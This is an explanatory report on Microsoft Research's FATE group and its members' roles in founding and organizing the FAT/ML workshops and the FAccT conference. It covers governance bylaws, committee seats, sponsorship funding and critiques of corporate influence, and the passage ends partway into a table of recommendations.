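# Microsoft Research's FATE group and the building of the fairness research field: FAT/ML, FAccT and NeurIPS

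## The FATE group and how computer science conferences are run

FATE (Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics in AI) is a group at Microsoft Research with members in New York and Montreal. They study how artificial intelligence affects the people subject to it, for instance when a system that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending treats some groups worse than others. Several members have also organized the meetings where researchers on these subjects present and publish their work. The two main ones are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. FAccT's partner and publisher is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. FAccT followed FAT/ML, a workshop series that began in 2014.

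Conference organizers have unusual influence in computer science because its researchers often publish their work at conferences. In many sciences, researchers use conferences to discuss work that will later appear in a journal. In computer science, they often submit complete papers to a conference, reviewers judge them, and the accepted ones are published in the conference's proceedings. The organizers therefore do much of what journal editors do elsewhere. They write the call for papers, which lists the subjects they welcome. They also recruit the reviewers, and so influence which disciplines' standards apply, and they set the procedure for accepting or rejecting papers. Unlike most journal editors, they usually hand over after a year to new organizers, who can change the rules.

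For its 2026 meeting, FAccT invited papers from computer science, engineering, the humanities, law and the social sciences. Authors submitted by January 13, saw preliminary reviews on February 20 and had four days to reply. On March 2 they learned whether the organizers had accepted their paper, rejected it or asked for a revision, an option introduced that year. Final decisions followed on April 8. According to a review of the process from FAccT (2026), 304 papers received a request to revise, and the organizers eventually accepted 216 of them, or 71%. Some of those papers would presumably have been accepted under the old procedure too, so the figure does not measure how many were accepted because of the change, but it gives an idea of how many papers one procedural decision can affect. The submission rules from FAccT (2025) also required every author to state whether and how they had used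 generative AI in preparing the manuscript.

### Workshops and chairs

A workshop is a small meeting attached to a larger conference. Volunteers propose one, and if the host conference agrees, they choose the theme, the speakers and any papers. Workshops usually publish no formal proceedings, and their organizers have no say over what the main conference accepts.

A researcher needs little standing in the field to start a workshop. Hanna Wallach and Jenn Wortman Vaughan, both now in FATE, were PhD students when they and Lisa Wainer started the Women in Machine Learning workshop. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2025), Wallach traced the idea to a hotel room at NeurIPS in 2005, when the conference drew about 600 people. Five women there tried to list the other women in machine learning and came up with about ten names. The organizers of the Grace Hopper conference, a meeting for women in computing,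 turned down their proposal for a session, so the three students ran their own event the day before the conference. The workshop has taken place every year since 2006.

A full conference divides the work more formally, as FAccT's bylaws set out (FAccT, 2023). The general chair is responsible for one year's meeting overall. Candidates nominate themselves about two years ahead, preferably in pairs, and propose a location when they do. The chosen chairs draft the budget, book the venue, recruit helpers and help choose the program chairs and keynote speakers, but they do not select the papers.

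The program chairs take office about a year before the conference. They write the call for papers, assemble the program committee (the body of reviewers) and have "full autonomy" over the papers and speakers in the program, except for keynotes. They also decide how many awards to give and for what. The bylaws require them to use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, and to have a way of catching conflicts of interest. They must also agree with the other organizers on the overall shape of the program, such as its length and the number of parallel sessions. At least one program chair must have no part in any paper that another submits, and a chair's own paper cannot win an award. Program chairs therefore usually have more influence than general chairs over the content of a field.

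Area chairs work under the program chairs. Each handles the papers in one subject or discipline, organizes their reviewers and usually recommends a decision, which the program chairs can overrule. An area chair can influence whether particular papers are accepted but cannot change the call for papers or the review procedure. Area chairs sometimes have other duties. FAccT reported that six of them sat on the committee that chose the best papers at its 2025 meeting. Alex Chouldechova, then a member of FATE, chaired the committee.

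### FAccT's two standing committees

Each year's chairs run that year's FAccT conference, and two standing committees keep FAccT running from year to year. The committees work under bylaws that FAccT last updated in October 2023.

The Executive Committee is the smaller of the two committees, with seven to nine members. It makes sure a conference happens each year, sets strategy and manages the selection of the chairs. It can vote by a two-thirds majority to remove a chair who is failing in the role or endangering the conference. Members serve a single three-year term under the bylaws, though the committee's web page still gives the old length of two years.

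The Steering Committee is larger and represents the wider community. Its members can serve two consecutive two-year terms. Several of its votes are binding, although the bylaws compare it to an advisory board. It approves candidates for general chair together with their proposed locations, and it approves the at-large members of the Executive Committee, who need not have organized an earlier conference. It can also change the bylaws if at least half its members vote and two-thirds of those voting agree.

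Neither committee picks papers. The bylaws ask Executive Committee members to stay out of organizing the program as far as possible, while Steering Committee members may take part freely. General and program chairs automatically join the Steering Committee, and each year the Executive Committee must invite at least one of that year's chairs to become a member. Someone who organizes one conference can therefore go on to help choose the organizers of several more.

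### Origin and aims of the group

When Fernando Diaz, a specialist in search engines and other ways of finding information, returned to Microsoft in 2018, Microsoft Research credited him with founding FATE in New York alongside Kate Crawford and Hanna Wallach. Crawford, who studies the social implications of AI, named the same three founders in a Microsoft Research podcast (2018). She described the group as coming into its third year and later as three years old, which puts its start in about 2015. It then had four people. Microsoft Research's *Sarah Bird*, a profile of the Microsoft executive, also counts Bird among the "founding researchers", a looser phrase that could describe an early member.

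Jennifer Chayes co-founded the New York laboratory in 2012, before the FATE group existed, according to the host of a podcast interview with her (Microsoft Research, 2018). By the time of the interview she directed both that laboratory and the one in Montreal, which followed in 2017 after Microsoft acquired a start-up there. Diaz, who had left New York for the music service Spotify, returned to set up a second FATE group in Montreal. He led it from June 2018 to July 2020, according to his CV, and later moved to Google. Alexandra Olteanu was a founding member of the Montreal team. Su Lin Blodgett joined Microsoft in Montreal as a postdoctoral researcher in 2020, according to Blodgett's CV.

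In the same interview, Chayes said that her three laboratories, the third of which was in New England, employed some of the founders of the field. She was speaking as the laboratories' director, and she did not distinguish between founding a line of research and founding the institutions around it.

The group's stated aims have changed little. In 2018 it wanted to develop computational techniques "both innovative and ethical", drawing on sociology, history and the social study of science and technology. In November 2026, Microsoft Research's *FATE* page uses "responsible" instead of "ethical". It also adds natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, to the group's subjects and lists more neighboring disciplines, including law, anthropology and human–computer interaction.

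Neither version lists running conferences among the aims. However, Microsoft asked for a strong record of service, with program committees as the first example, in an early notice for a postdoctoral post in FATE. The website gotcha! reposted the notice without a clear date. Researchers everywhere do this volunteer work as part of an academic career, so the requirement is weak evidence that Microsoft planned to influence the field through its conferences.

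### Members

Membership has changed often enough that each list needs a date. The oldest list here, from Microsoft Research, is undated, but it is probably from about 2023, because it lists Wallach as partner research manager, a title she also held in a September 2023 episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023). The next two come from saved copies of the group's page, Microsoft Research's *FATE*, which still included Chouldechova in December 2025 but no longer did in February 2026. The latest is from Microsoft Research's *FATE* (2017), a page the company created in March 2017 and last modified on May 6, 2026.

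| Member | Title in February 2026 | About 2023 | Dec. 2025 | Feb. 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna Wallach | Vice President and Distinguished Scientist | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Solon Barocas | Senior Principal Researcher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kate Crawford | Senior Principal Researcher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Jenn Wortman Vaughan | Senior Principal Research Manager | yes | yes | yes | yes |
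| Miro Dudík | Senior Principal Researcher Manager | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Alexandra Olteanu | Principal Researcher | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Su Lin Blodgett | Principal Researcher | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Alex Chouldechova | not listed | yes | yes | no | no |
| Agathe Balayn | Postdoctoral researcher | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Darya Moldavskaya | Senior Technical Program Manager | no | yes | yes | yes |
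| Matthew Vogel | Principal Technical Program Manager | no | yes | yes | no |
| Wesley Deng | not listed | no | no | no | yes |

The list from about 2023 also included Hal Daumé III, Q. Vera Liao, Nicolas Le Roux and Daricia Wilkinson, who are not on the later lists.

Some members hold other posts. Wallach, whose roles at NeurIPS include a term as general chair, also leads the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, a Microsoft team that works on evaluating generative AI systems, according to her Microsoft Research profile. Barocas teaches as an adjunct at Cornell University and is a co-founder of FAccT, according to his Microsoft Research profile. Crawford's profile there lists her as a research professor at the University of Southern California.

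Olteanu and Blodgett, the Montreal members, are missing from the May 2026 list, but this does not prove that they have left Microsoft. In September 2026, the *Alexandra Olteanu* page on the website of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, still described her as a principal researcher at Microsoft and a founding member of FATE's Montreal team. Blodgett's position is less clear, because Mila's *Su Lin Blodgett* page listed her in July 2026 as an independent research visitor.

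### Which offices count as the group's

This report counts a conference position as FATE's only if the person holding it belonged to the group at the time. It excludes positions held by other Microsoft employees and by people who had not yet joined FATE.

Counting the 2019 conference's organizers by employer gives a different result from counting them by membership in FATE. FAccT's *ACM FAT\* 2019 Committees* page, which uses the conference's earlier name, lists danah boyd of "Microsoft Research/Data & Society" as one of the two general chairs. That position would count as Microsoft's by employer, but it does not count as FATE's, because boyd is on none of the group's lists and Crawford, describing the New York research scene in 2018, mentioned boyd as the head of Data & Society, a separate research institute. Of the two program chairs that year, only Diaz counts, because he was leading FATE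 in Montreal, while Chouldechova was at Carnegie Mellon University and joined FATE afterwards.

The rule also excludes the Women in Machine Learning workshop, which Wallach and Wortman Vaughan started about nine years before FATE existed. It is harder to apply to Barocas, whose dates in the group are unclear. The undated job notice lists him in the group, but in February 2018 Crawford described him as being at Cornell, so he may have belonged to FATE, left and returned.

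Blodgett is a borderline case. FAccT's *community agreements* for the June 2026 meeting list her as a general chair under Mila, with no mention of Microsoft. But she was still on the FATE list that February, and general chairs normally take on the job about two years ahead. She probably did much of her work on the conference while in the group, so her role counts with that qualification.

Even if an office passes the test, Microsoft has no authority to direct it. All members of the Steering Committee declare to FAccT that they act as individuals and not on behalf of an employer or funder, and FAccT attaches a similar notice to its list of Executive Committee members. Employers could still influence members indirectly, through shared assumptions or members' concern for their jobs. The bylaws require members of both committees to disclose their employers, funding sources and financial interests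 for at least the five years before their nomination. In her Steering Committee statement, for example, Olteanu names Microsoft as her employer and mentions projects with Mila researchers that Microsoft Research pays for.

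## From the FAT/ML workshop to the FAccT conference

Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt started FAT/ML with a one-day workshop in Montreal on December 12, 2014. It was one of 18 workshops that day at NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, according to the 2014 conference program.

The NIPS description of the workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, mentions "growing anxieties" about machine learning's role in important decisions, such as those in employment, health care and policing. It cites a White House report on big data, which followed a 90-day review that President Obama called for at the start of 2014. The report warned that decisions based on large collections of data could discriminate even if nobody intended it, and that opaque algorithms could threaten people's autonomy. It recommended more technical expertise to stop discrimination, and more research.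 Barocas and Hardt presented their workshop as a response.

They asked machine learning researchers how a classifier, a program that sorts people or things into categories, could be accurate without discriminating. They also asked which mathematical definitions of fairness are meaningful, and whether a classifier would stay accurate once the public could see which signals it relied on. Other questions were how to design classifiers that people can interpret and how to test an existing one for compliance with a policy.

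### The talks in Montreal

Cathy O'Neil, who had left her job in 2011 to study these questions and write a book about them, attended most of the day and also participated. Before the event, she wrote on her blog, mathbabe, that the organizers had put her on the closing panel with Rayid Ghani and Foster Provost (*FATML and next Saturday’s Eric Garner protest*, 2014).

O'Neil's report afterwards on her blog mathbabe, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), describes work that was already quite varied. Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had created fake web users who differed only in gender, and found that Google showed the "men" far more career-coaching advertisements promoting jobs that paid over $200,000. O'Neil noted that the advertisers might have chosen to target men. Sorelle Friedler presented work with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian on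 why removing race from a hiring model can fail, since other information, such as a zip code, can stand in for it. They defined precisely when such information had been removed. They also proposed ranking people only against others in their own group, which O'Neil supported and called essentially affirmative action.

Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records that could prove an organization had applied the same algorithm to everyone. O'Neil pointed out that these records would not show that the algorithm was fair. David Robinson and Harlan Yu described their work with policymakers and civil rights groups in Washington.

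Hanna Wallach also spoke. She was then a Microsoft researcher in New York and a faculty member at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to Microsoft's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015). She wanted social scientists to work alongside machine learning specialists. O'Neil liked the idea but doubted that it would spread to finance, which, unlike Microsoft and Bell Labs, had no tradition of employing social scientists.

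Wallach's talk gave Microsoft a presence at the first workshop, but it does not make the company a founder. According to Microsoft's page about the talk, *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, Barocas and Hardt organized the event. FATE began in about 2015, so it probably did not exist at the time.

### Later workshops

The second workshop took place in Lille, France, on July 11, 2015, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The call for papers, which the Slovenian blog Podatkovje reposted as *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), lists seven organizers: Barocas (Princeton), Hardt (IBM), Friedler (Haverford College), Kroll (Princeton), Scheidegger (University of Arizona), Venkatasubramanian (University of Utah) and Wallach (Microsoft Research). The last five had spoken at the first workshop or contributed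 to work that others presented there.

Wallach was the only Microsoft organizer of the Lille workshop. Hers is the earliest organizing role that might count as FATE's, although the group was so new that it could have started either before or after the workshop.

The FAT/ML workshops continued after the first FAT\* conference in February 2018. The fifth workshop ran for two days in Stockholm that July, again alongside ICML. In its call, FAT/ML (2018) gave special emphasis to causal inference, the study of what causes an outcome rather than what predicts it. It also asked who should decide what is fair, and whether there were dangers in turning fairness into a computational problem.

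### The first conference

The first FAT\* conference took place at New York University's law school on February 23 and 24, 2018. It built on FAT/ML and on similar workshops about recommender systems, natural language processing and the transparency of data and algorithms. In a press release the month before, the organizers said they expected over 450 people, including policymakers and researchers (FAT\*, 2018). Barocas, by then an assistant professor at Cornell, was the general chair. Friedler was a program chair with Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, and Kroll and Venkatasubramanian handled the press.

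A committee of 46 researchers chose the program, which had 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials. One of the two best paper prizes went to Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson, who calculated how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be fairer. The other went to Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues for a case study of a system that predicts risk for a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

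Funding came from Google, Facebook Research, the software company H2O.ai, the MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Microsoft did not provide funding, but some of its staff helped select papers. According to ACM FAccT's list of organizers, danah boyd, of Microsoft Research and Data & Society, co-chaired the track for law, policy and social science. Four of the 46 committee members also worked at Microsoft Research, including Timnit Gebru in New York.

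For authors, the conference's main advantage over a workshop was publication. FAT/ML accepted papers of up to four pages, plus references, and posted them on its website as "non-archival", meaning they did not count as formally published and authors could still submit the work elsewhere. PMLR, a series of machine learning proceedings, published the conference's papers at full length. The child protection study, for example, runs to 15 pages. Papers in such proceedings count like journal articles in computer science, so a researcher could now build a career on fairness papers without persuading a general machine learning conference to accept them.

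The organizers could also recruit reviewers from law and the social sciences, and they no longer needed a host conference to approve the event each year. But in some of those disciplines, formal publication can prevent authors from later publishing the same work in a journal or law review. According to its 2027 call for papers, FAccT now offers a non-archival option, in which only the abstract appears in the proceedings. Most authors have preferred full publication.

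The conference was partly a result of the field's growth. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, an October 2018 survey, described two years of "unprecedented explosion" in academic interest and cited the new archival conference as one sign that a niche topic had become a major subfield.

### Benthall's critique

Sebastian Benthall, a research scientist at New York University, attended the first meeting and thought it was successful and very promising. But in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, he also argued that many of the researchers were looking for technical remedies for social and economic problems.

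Benthall called one tendency the "mathematization of ethics" and gave Menon and Williamson's prize-winning paper as an example. Computer scientists had found that several definitions of fairness are incompatible, so a system that satisfies one may have to violate another. In his view, this made the choice of definition a political one that mathematics could not settle.

Benthall also thought that computer science had little to do with why large technology companies were powerful or sometimes abused their power. Companies respond to profit, regulation and customers, and would have reasons to be unfair even if a fair algorithm were available. Few of the papers criticized large companies directly, and many instead examined software used by local governments. Benthall suggested that this might be because the companies were powerful, but he offered no evidence. City agencies may simply have been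 easier to study.

Benthall had a different concern about one paper that did examine companies. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had shown that commercial facial recognition worked less well on women and people with darker skin, especially darker-skinned women. They reported with pride that some of the companies had improved their products. Some in the audience saw this as a victory for accountability, while others found it hard to celebrate more effective surveillance. Benthall wanted the conference to add a "J" to its name, for justice.

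The conference never added the letter, but it has since made more room for this kind of criticism. In 2020 the organizers introduced sessions called CRAFT, for "Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency". ACM FAT\*'s *The 2020 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* invited proposals from activists, artists and journalists as well as academics, and Venkatasubramanian was one of the three CRAFT chairs. Shin (2020), who had attended every meeting so far, described the sessions in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* as an attempt to open up discussion between disciplines. One session was titled "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy".

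The 2027 call goes further on Benthall's first point by excluding work that does not engage deeply with the social side of computing, and it includes justice and power among its topics. Critical work is still a minority of the program. Of the 325 papers FAccT accepted in 2026, 40 had "power and practice" as their main area, compared with 115 for evaluations.

### How much of the founding belongs to Microsoft

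Barocas now works at Microsoft and is a co-founder of both FAT/ML and the conference, so it is easy to credit the company with founding them. His employers at the time suggest otherwise:

- **April 2015:** Princeton, in the call for the second workshop.
- **2017:** both Microsoft Research and Cornell, in the committee list of FAccTRec, the workshop on recommender systems.
- **2018 and 2019:** Cornell, in the conference's own lists.
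- **2023:** both Microsoft Research and Cornell, in the committee list from ACM FAccT.
- **2026:** Microsoft Research, in the conference's list of area chairs.

After Princeton, Barocas worked with FATE as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft, according to a 2018 biography from the World Science Festival. He left for Cornell but had returned by the 2022 conference, when Microsoft Research listed him among its people on the Steering Committee.

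He probably did some of the planning for the 2018 conference in 2017, while he still had a connection to Microsoft, so the company may have indirectly supported that work. But he started the workshop before he joined FATE and chaired the first conference after he had left. Hardt was at IBM, and both program chairs were at universities. Microsoft contributed to the founding mainly through Wallach's work on the early workshops and its employees' reviewing for the first conference.

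The other founders also stayed involved. Venkatasubramanian helped run the doctoral consortium in 2019 and was a policy chair in 2026, and FAccT lists Friedler on its Executive Committee that year.

### FATE members among the yearly organizers

FATE members held more positions once the conference was established. The table lists each year's chairs, including area chairs, but leaves out ordinary reviewers and the two standing committees. The last column lists people who joined FATE later or had already left, with their employer at the time.

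| Year | FATE members | Later or former members |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fernando Diaz, program co-chair; Alexandra Olteanu, tutorials co-chair | Alex Chouldechova (Carnegie Mellon), program co-chair; Solon Barocas (Cornell), sponsorship co-chair |
| 2020 | None among the general or CRAFT chairs | None among the general or CRAFT chairs |
| 2021 | Jenn Wortman Vaughan, area chair | None among the general or program chairs |
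| 2022 | None among the general chairs | None among the general chairs |
| 2023 | Hal Daumé III, Q. Vera Liao, Olteanu and Wortman Vaughan, area chairs | Diaz (Google), area chair |
| 2024 | Olteanu, program co-chair; Su Lin Blodgett, Liao and Wortman Vaughan, area chairs | – |
| 2025 | Chouldechova, chair of the best paper committee | – |
| 2026 | Blodgett, general co-chair (listed under Mila); Olteanu, doctoral colloquium co-chair and area chair; Agathe Balayn, registration co-chair and area chair; Barocas, area chair | Wesley Deng (Carnegie Mellon), social co-chair and area chair |

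The entries for 2019 and 2026 come from ACM FAccT's committee lists. Wortman Vaughan's entry for 2021 rests on the assumption that she already belonged to FATE, since the oldest member list used here is from about 2023. Deng is a borderline case because he was on FATE's list by May 2026, a month before the meeting, but had presumably done much of his work for the conference while at Carnegie Mellon.

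From 2020 to 2022, the conference ran without FATE members in its most senior positions. Mireille Hildebrandt and Carlos Castillo were the general chairs in 2020, according to ACM FAT\*'s *2020 program* (2020). They appointed separate committees to select papers in computer science, in law, and in the social sciences and humanities. In 2021, none of the three general chairs or four program chairs came from FATE. The four general chairs for 2022, Charles Isbell, Seth Lazar, Alice Oh and Alice Xiang, were not from FATE either. Microsoft's summary of its contributions that year mentions members of the standing committees but no conference chairs.

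Of the FATE members in the table, Diaz and Olteanu had the most influence over the papers because they were program co-chairs. None of the program chairs for 2027 is from Microsoft. They are Remi Denton (Google), David Leslie (Queen Mary University of London), Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux (University of St. Gallen) and Isabel Valera (Saarland University).

### A program chair's year

Olteanu was one of FAccT's program chairs in 2024. In 2021, according to ACM FAccT (2021), at least three reviewers read each paper and the area chairs proposed which ones to accept. The program chairs and general chairs then met online to review every proposed decision and discuss the borderline papers. They accepted 82 of 328 papers.

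By 2026 there were too many papers for the program chairs to rely on one such meeting. They recruited 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, rejected 52 papers that broke the submission rules, and arranged nearly 2,800 reviews of the rest. Area chairs made most decisions and consulted the program chairs on some. The program chairs also chased reviewers who stopped responding, found emergency replacements and selected the keynote speakers.

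During Olteanu's term, seven of the area chairs for FAccT 2024 worked at Microsoft, three of them in FATE, according to Microsoft Research's *Microsoft at FAccT 2024* (2024). The conference accepted seven papers with Microsoft authors, including three co-written by FATE members. Olteanu was not an author of any of them. One of the seven papers, a study of gender bias in Hindi language technology, won a best paper award, but none of its authors was in FATE.

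These figures do not suggest that having a program chair from FATE helped Microsoft's researchers publish. The company had counted 17 accepted papers in 2022, more than twice as many. The comparison is rough because the number of papers its researchers submitted may also have changed.

### Growth and change of name

The conference carried the ACM's name by its second meeting, in Atlanta in 2019. The organizers announced there that they would replace the name FAT\*, according to a later FAccT call for papers. They adopted the name FAccT just after the January 2020 meeting in Barcelona, the conference's first in Europe.

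Submissions rose from 162 in 2019 to 290 in 2020 and 328 in 2021. They reached 812 in 2025 and a record 985 in 2026, when the conference accepted 33% of them. The pool of reviewers has grown from the original committee of 46 to 640, but the 2026 program chairs said it had not kept up with submissions. They advised their successors to start recruiting earlier and to limit each reviewer to four or five papers.

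## Microsoft's weight in FAccT's governance and funding

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) accused FAccT of corporate capture in a paper published at the conference itself, *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*. They meant that company money and staff were shaping what researchers ask, publish and leave unsaid. They named Microsoft, Google and Facebook, but their complaint was about the technology industry in general.

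Their argument starts with medicine, where companies have long paid for research on their own products. Reviews of drug trials have found that company sponsorship makes favorable published results more likely. Even when a trial's methods are sound, someone still chooses which results to publish and how to interpret them. Tobacco companies were less direct, funding scientists whose work did not threaten them, such as those studying heredity and cancer. The companies' lawyers then cited the findings to cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung disease.

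Young and colleagues argue that technology companies look committed to ethics because they sponsor FAccT, employ some of its organizers and write some of its papers. Many papers at the conference treat harm as a technical fault in data or models, and the people harmed rarely get to speak. FAccT also publishes company-funded and critical studies in the same proceedings. In Young and colleagues' view, this gives both the same authority, so critics who publish or review there end up endorsing research they would otherwise reject.

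### The hiring-software audit

Their main example is a FAccT 2021 paper by Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and seven co-authors. It describes an audit of software from Pymetrics, a company that helps employers choose among job applicants. Pymetrics trains a model on the test answers of workers an employer considers successful, then scores applicants by how closely they resemble those workers.

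Wilson's team checked the software against a US guideline on discrimination in hiring and found that it met the standard. Under the guideline, a selection process has an "adverse impact" if any group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women should pass.

Pymetrics helped fund the research, limited its scope and employed four of the eight authors, including its chief executive. The published paper disclosed this and stated that the company had not altered the methods or results. But the reviewers may not have known, because double-blind review hid the authors' names and FAccT did not yet require full funding disclosures at that stage. Young and colleagues doubted that the authors would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They also objected that the audit relied on a narrow definition of fairness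 and did not address how employers might use such software to defend themselves against discrimination claims.

Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited", which Young and colleagues present as a consequence of the paper's acceptance. But the company post they cite is dated May 2020, before the 2021 conference, so it isn't evidence that Pymetrics used FAccT's approval in its marketing.

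Wilson was on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper. The critics do not claim that he influenced the decision, and the committee does not select papers. He worked for a university, so a limit on seats for company employees would not have excluded him. The case is better evidence of a problem with company-funded research than of a problem with company employees holding conference office.

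### Influence, or only the conditions for it

Young and colleagues also found at least one company employee on the Executive Committee and at least nine on the Steering Committee. Their employers included Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sony.

Some people in the field shared their concern. For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organizers, and 60 replied. One respondent wanted FAccT to "be more careful" about giving key positions to researchers from large technology companies, and another proposed limiting their role on the organizing committee. Others hoped FAccT could find a way for industry to contribute, and one noted that industry employs many good researchers. The 6.5% response rate is too low to show how common any of these views were. The survey is also not fully independent of the critique, because Laufer and colleagues thank Young,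 among others, for helping to develop their research materials.

This evidence shows that companies had opportunities to influence FAccT's papers, but not that they used their positions at the conference to do so. Neither paper compares how reviewers treated similar submissions from companies and universities, or identifies a case in which an organizer intervened on behalf of an employer, either of which might be stronger evidence.

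The critics' clearest example of a company interfering with research involves Google, which they say tried to censor "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper by Timnit Gebru and others that criticized Google's business. But Google put pressure on its own employees, and FAccT published the paper. If this kind of influence succeeded, it would be hard to detect at a conference because the conference would never receive the paper, so the lack of direct evidence is only weakly reassuring.

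Company money does not always keep critics out. In 2020 Google's AI ethics team rented the space for a fair of self-published magazines that included groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. Young and colleagues call the fair FAccT's most successful example of including activists, although they also say it made Google look radical.

### The sponsorship review

The Steering Committee had its own argument about sponsorship by email in November and December 2021. After a letter of concern, the Executive Committee commissioned a review and asked the reviewers to consider seriously whether FAccT should seek money only from foundations. Solon Barocas of Microsoft Research and Mireille Hildebrandt, who was at universities in Brussels and Nijmegen, wrote the resulting *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023).

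The review reports that FAccT raised $365,000 from sponsors in 2022, which covered nearly half of its expenses. Companies gave 71% and foundations the rest. DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and the foundation Luminate each gave $75,000. Microsoft gave $5,000, or 1.4%, the smallest contribution listed. The review covers sponsorship of the conference but not of the research presented there, so it does not address cases like the Pymetrics audit.

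Microsoft had far more weight on the Steering Committee. Its employees held 7 of the 72 seats, and 7 of the 18 held by people with ties to companies that often sponsor conferences. Google and DeepMind, which shared a parent company, held four between them. Barocas and Hildebrandt called Microsoft "particularly over-represented" and wrote that this threatened the conference's perceived, and perhaps real, independence. They also wrote that "Solon [Barocas] is himself conflicted."

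Six of the seven are on Microsoft Research's list of FATE members from about 2023: Barocas, Alex Chouldechova, Hal Daumé III, Alexandra Olteanu, Hanna Wallach and Jenn Wortman Vaughan. Brent Hecht, who worked at both Microsoft and Northwestern University, is not on it. FATE members therefore held about 8% of the committee's seats and a third of the seats with corporate ties.

Microsoft did not necessarily plan this concentration. Past chairs are natural candidates for the committee, and Microsoft hired some of them, including Chouldechova and Barocas, after they had chaired the conference. Fernando Diaz, by contrast, had moved from FATE to Google and counted toward Google's total in 2023.

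The seven votes held by Microsoft's employees would not have been enough to control the committee. A sponsorship vote needed a quorum of just over half the members, or 37 people. If only 37 voted, Microsoft's employees could have cast up to 19% of the votes. They had more power to force a vote on a returning sponsor, which took only two objections. Nothing in the review suggests that they ever acted together.

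### Committee seats over time

The table shows the people on each committee whom FAccT or Microsoft associated with the company at the time.

| Date | Executive Committee | Steering Committee | FATE members among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Timnit Gebru (1 of 7) | No list available | Unclear |
| 2022 | Alex Chouldechova | Nine people | Probably six |
| July 2023 | Chouldechova (1 of 6) | Seven of 72 | Six |
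| Summer 2026 | Jenn Wortman Vaughan (1 of 8) | None of 38 | Wortman Vaughan |

ACM FAccT's Executive Committee in 2019 included Gebru, listed under Microsoft Research, Barocas, under Cornell, and Hecht, under Northwestern. The FATE lists begin too late to show whether Gebru was in that group. FAccT's list of former members gives Gebru's employer as Google and adds Microsoft Research to Hecht's entry, so both may have changed jobs during their terms.

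The nine names for 2022 come from Microsoft. They are the seven in the review plus danah boyd and Cynthia Dwork, whom the review lists only under Harvard. If Microsoft alone had nine people on the committee, the critics' figure of at least nine for the whole industry was probably too low. Counts like these depend on which employers people list. For example, the review lists Richard Zemel under the University of Toronto, but he reported in a statement FAccT published later that he had also worked for Amazon since January 2022.

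By 2026 Microsoft's presence was much smaller. FAccT (2026) named eight Executive Committee members in its community agreements for that year's meeting, and Wortman Vaughan was the only one from a company. Meg Young, who was first author on the corporate capture paper, was also a member. Her co-author Peaks Krafft has been on the Steering Committee since April 2023.

FAccT listed 38 Steering Committee members in August 2026, none with a Microsoft affiliation. It listed no employer for Su Lin Blodgett, who had joined the committee in October 2025. Microsoft Research still listed her as a member of FATE in February 2026, so she belonged to both the group and the committee for at least a few months.

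Ordinary turnover could explain most of this decline. Everyone on the 2026 list began their current term in April 2023 or later, so the earlier members, regardless of employer, had either left or started a new term.

### Arguments about company money

Barocas and Hildebrandt identified six risks of sponsorship. Sponsors might influence which questions researchers ask or how they present their results. They might gain an undeserved good reputation, and people who object to them might stay away from the conference. Sponsorship could also give companies an advantage in recruiting, and a conference that depends on their money would find it hard to refuse their demands.

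The main argument for accepting the money is that it makes the conference cheaper to attend. In 2022 FAccT spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants, slightly more than it collected in registration fees. According to the review, without sponsors, fees would have fallen nearly $200,000 short of essential costs. However, the items listed as essential add up to $336,500, not the stated $386,500, so the gap would have been about $150,000.

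Barocas and Hildebrandt also doubted that foundations were a cleaner source of funding. Many foundations got their money from the technology industry and invest in the same companies that FAccT might want to avoid. Foundations also support civil society groups, which have fewer other funders and might lose grants to an academic conference.

They also argue that sponsorship works like a tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. The comparison is weak because a sponsor, unlike a taxpayer, can stop paying when it dislikes the results, which is why dependence on sponsorship is a risk. They partly acknowledge this by writing that sponsors might support only the conferences that suit their interests.

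### The votes on Google and Meta

In 2022 the Steering Committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that such votes might punish companies for recent controversies while sparing similar ones. The sponsor list supports their concern, since FAccT accepted $75,000 that year from DeepMind, which Alphabet owned along with Google.

The voting procedure described in the review had no rule requiring members with a conflict of interest to abstain, so Microsoft employees could apparently vote on whether to accept money from two of their employer's competitors.

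The authors nevertheless advised against detailed criteria for choosing sponsors. They thought that precise rules would miss some bad conduct and catch some harmless conduct, and that volunteers did not have time to investigate every company. A sponsor that passed a formal test could also present the result as an endorsement. They preferred to let each year's chairs judge sponsors against FAccT's strategic plan, with a vote if at least two committee members objected.

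### What FAccT does now

The review made 22 recommendations, which were awaiting the Steering Committee's approval in August 2023. The table compares the main ones with FAccT's current policy and its 2026 committees.

| Recommendation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
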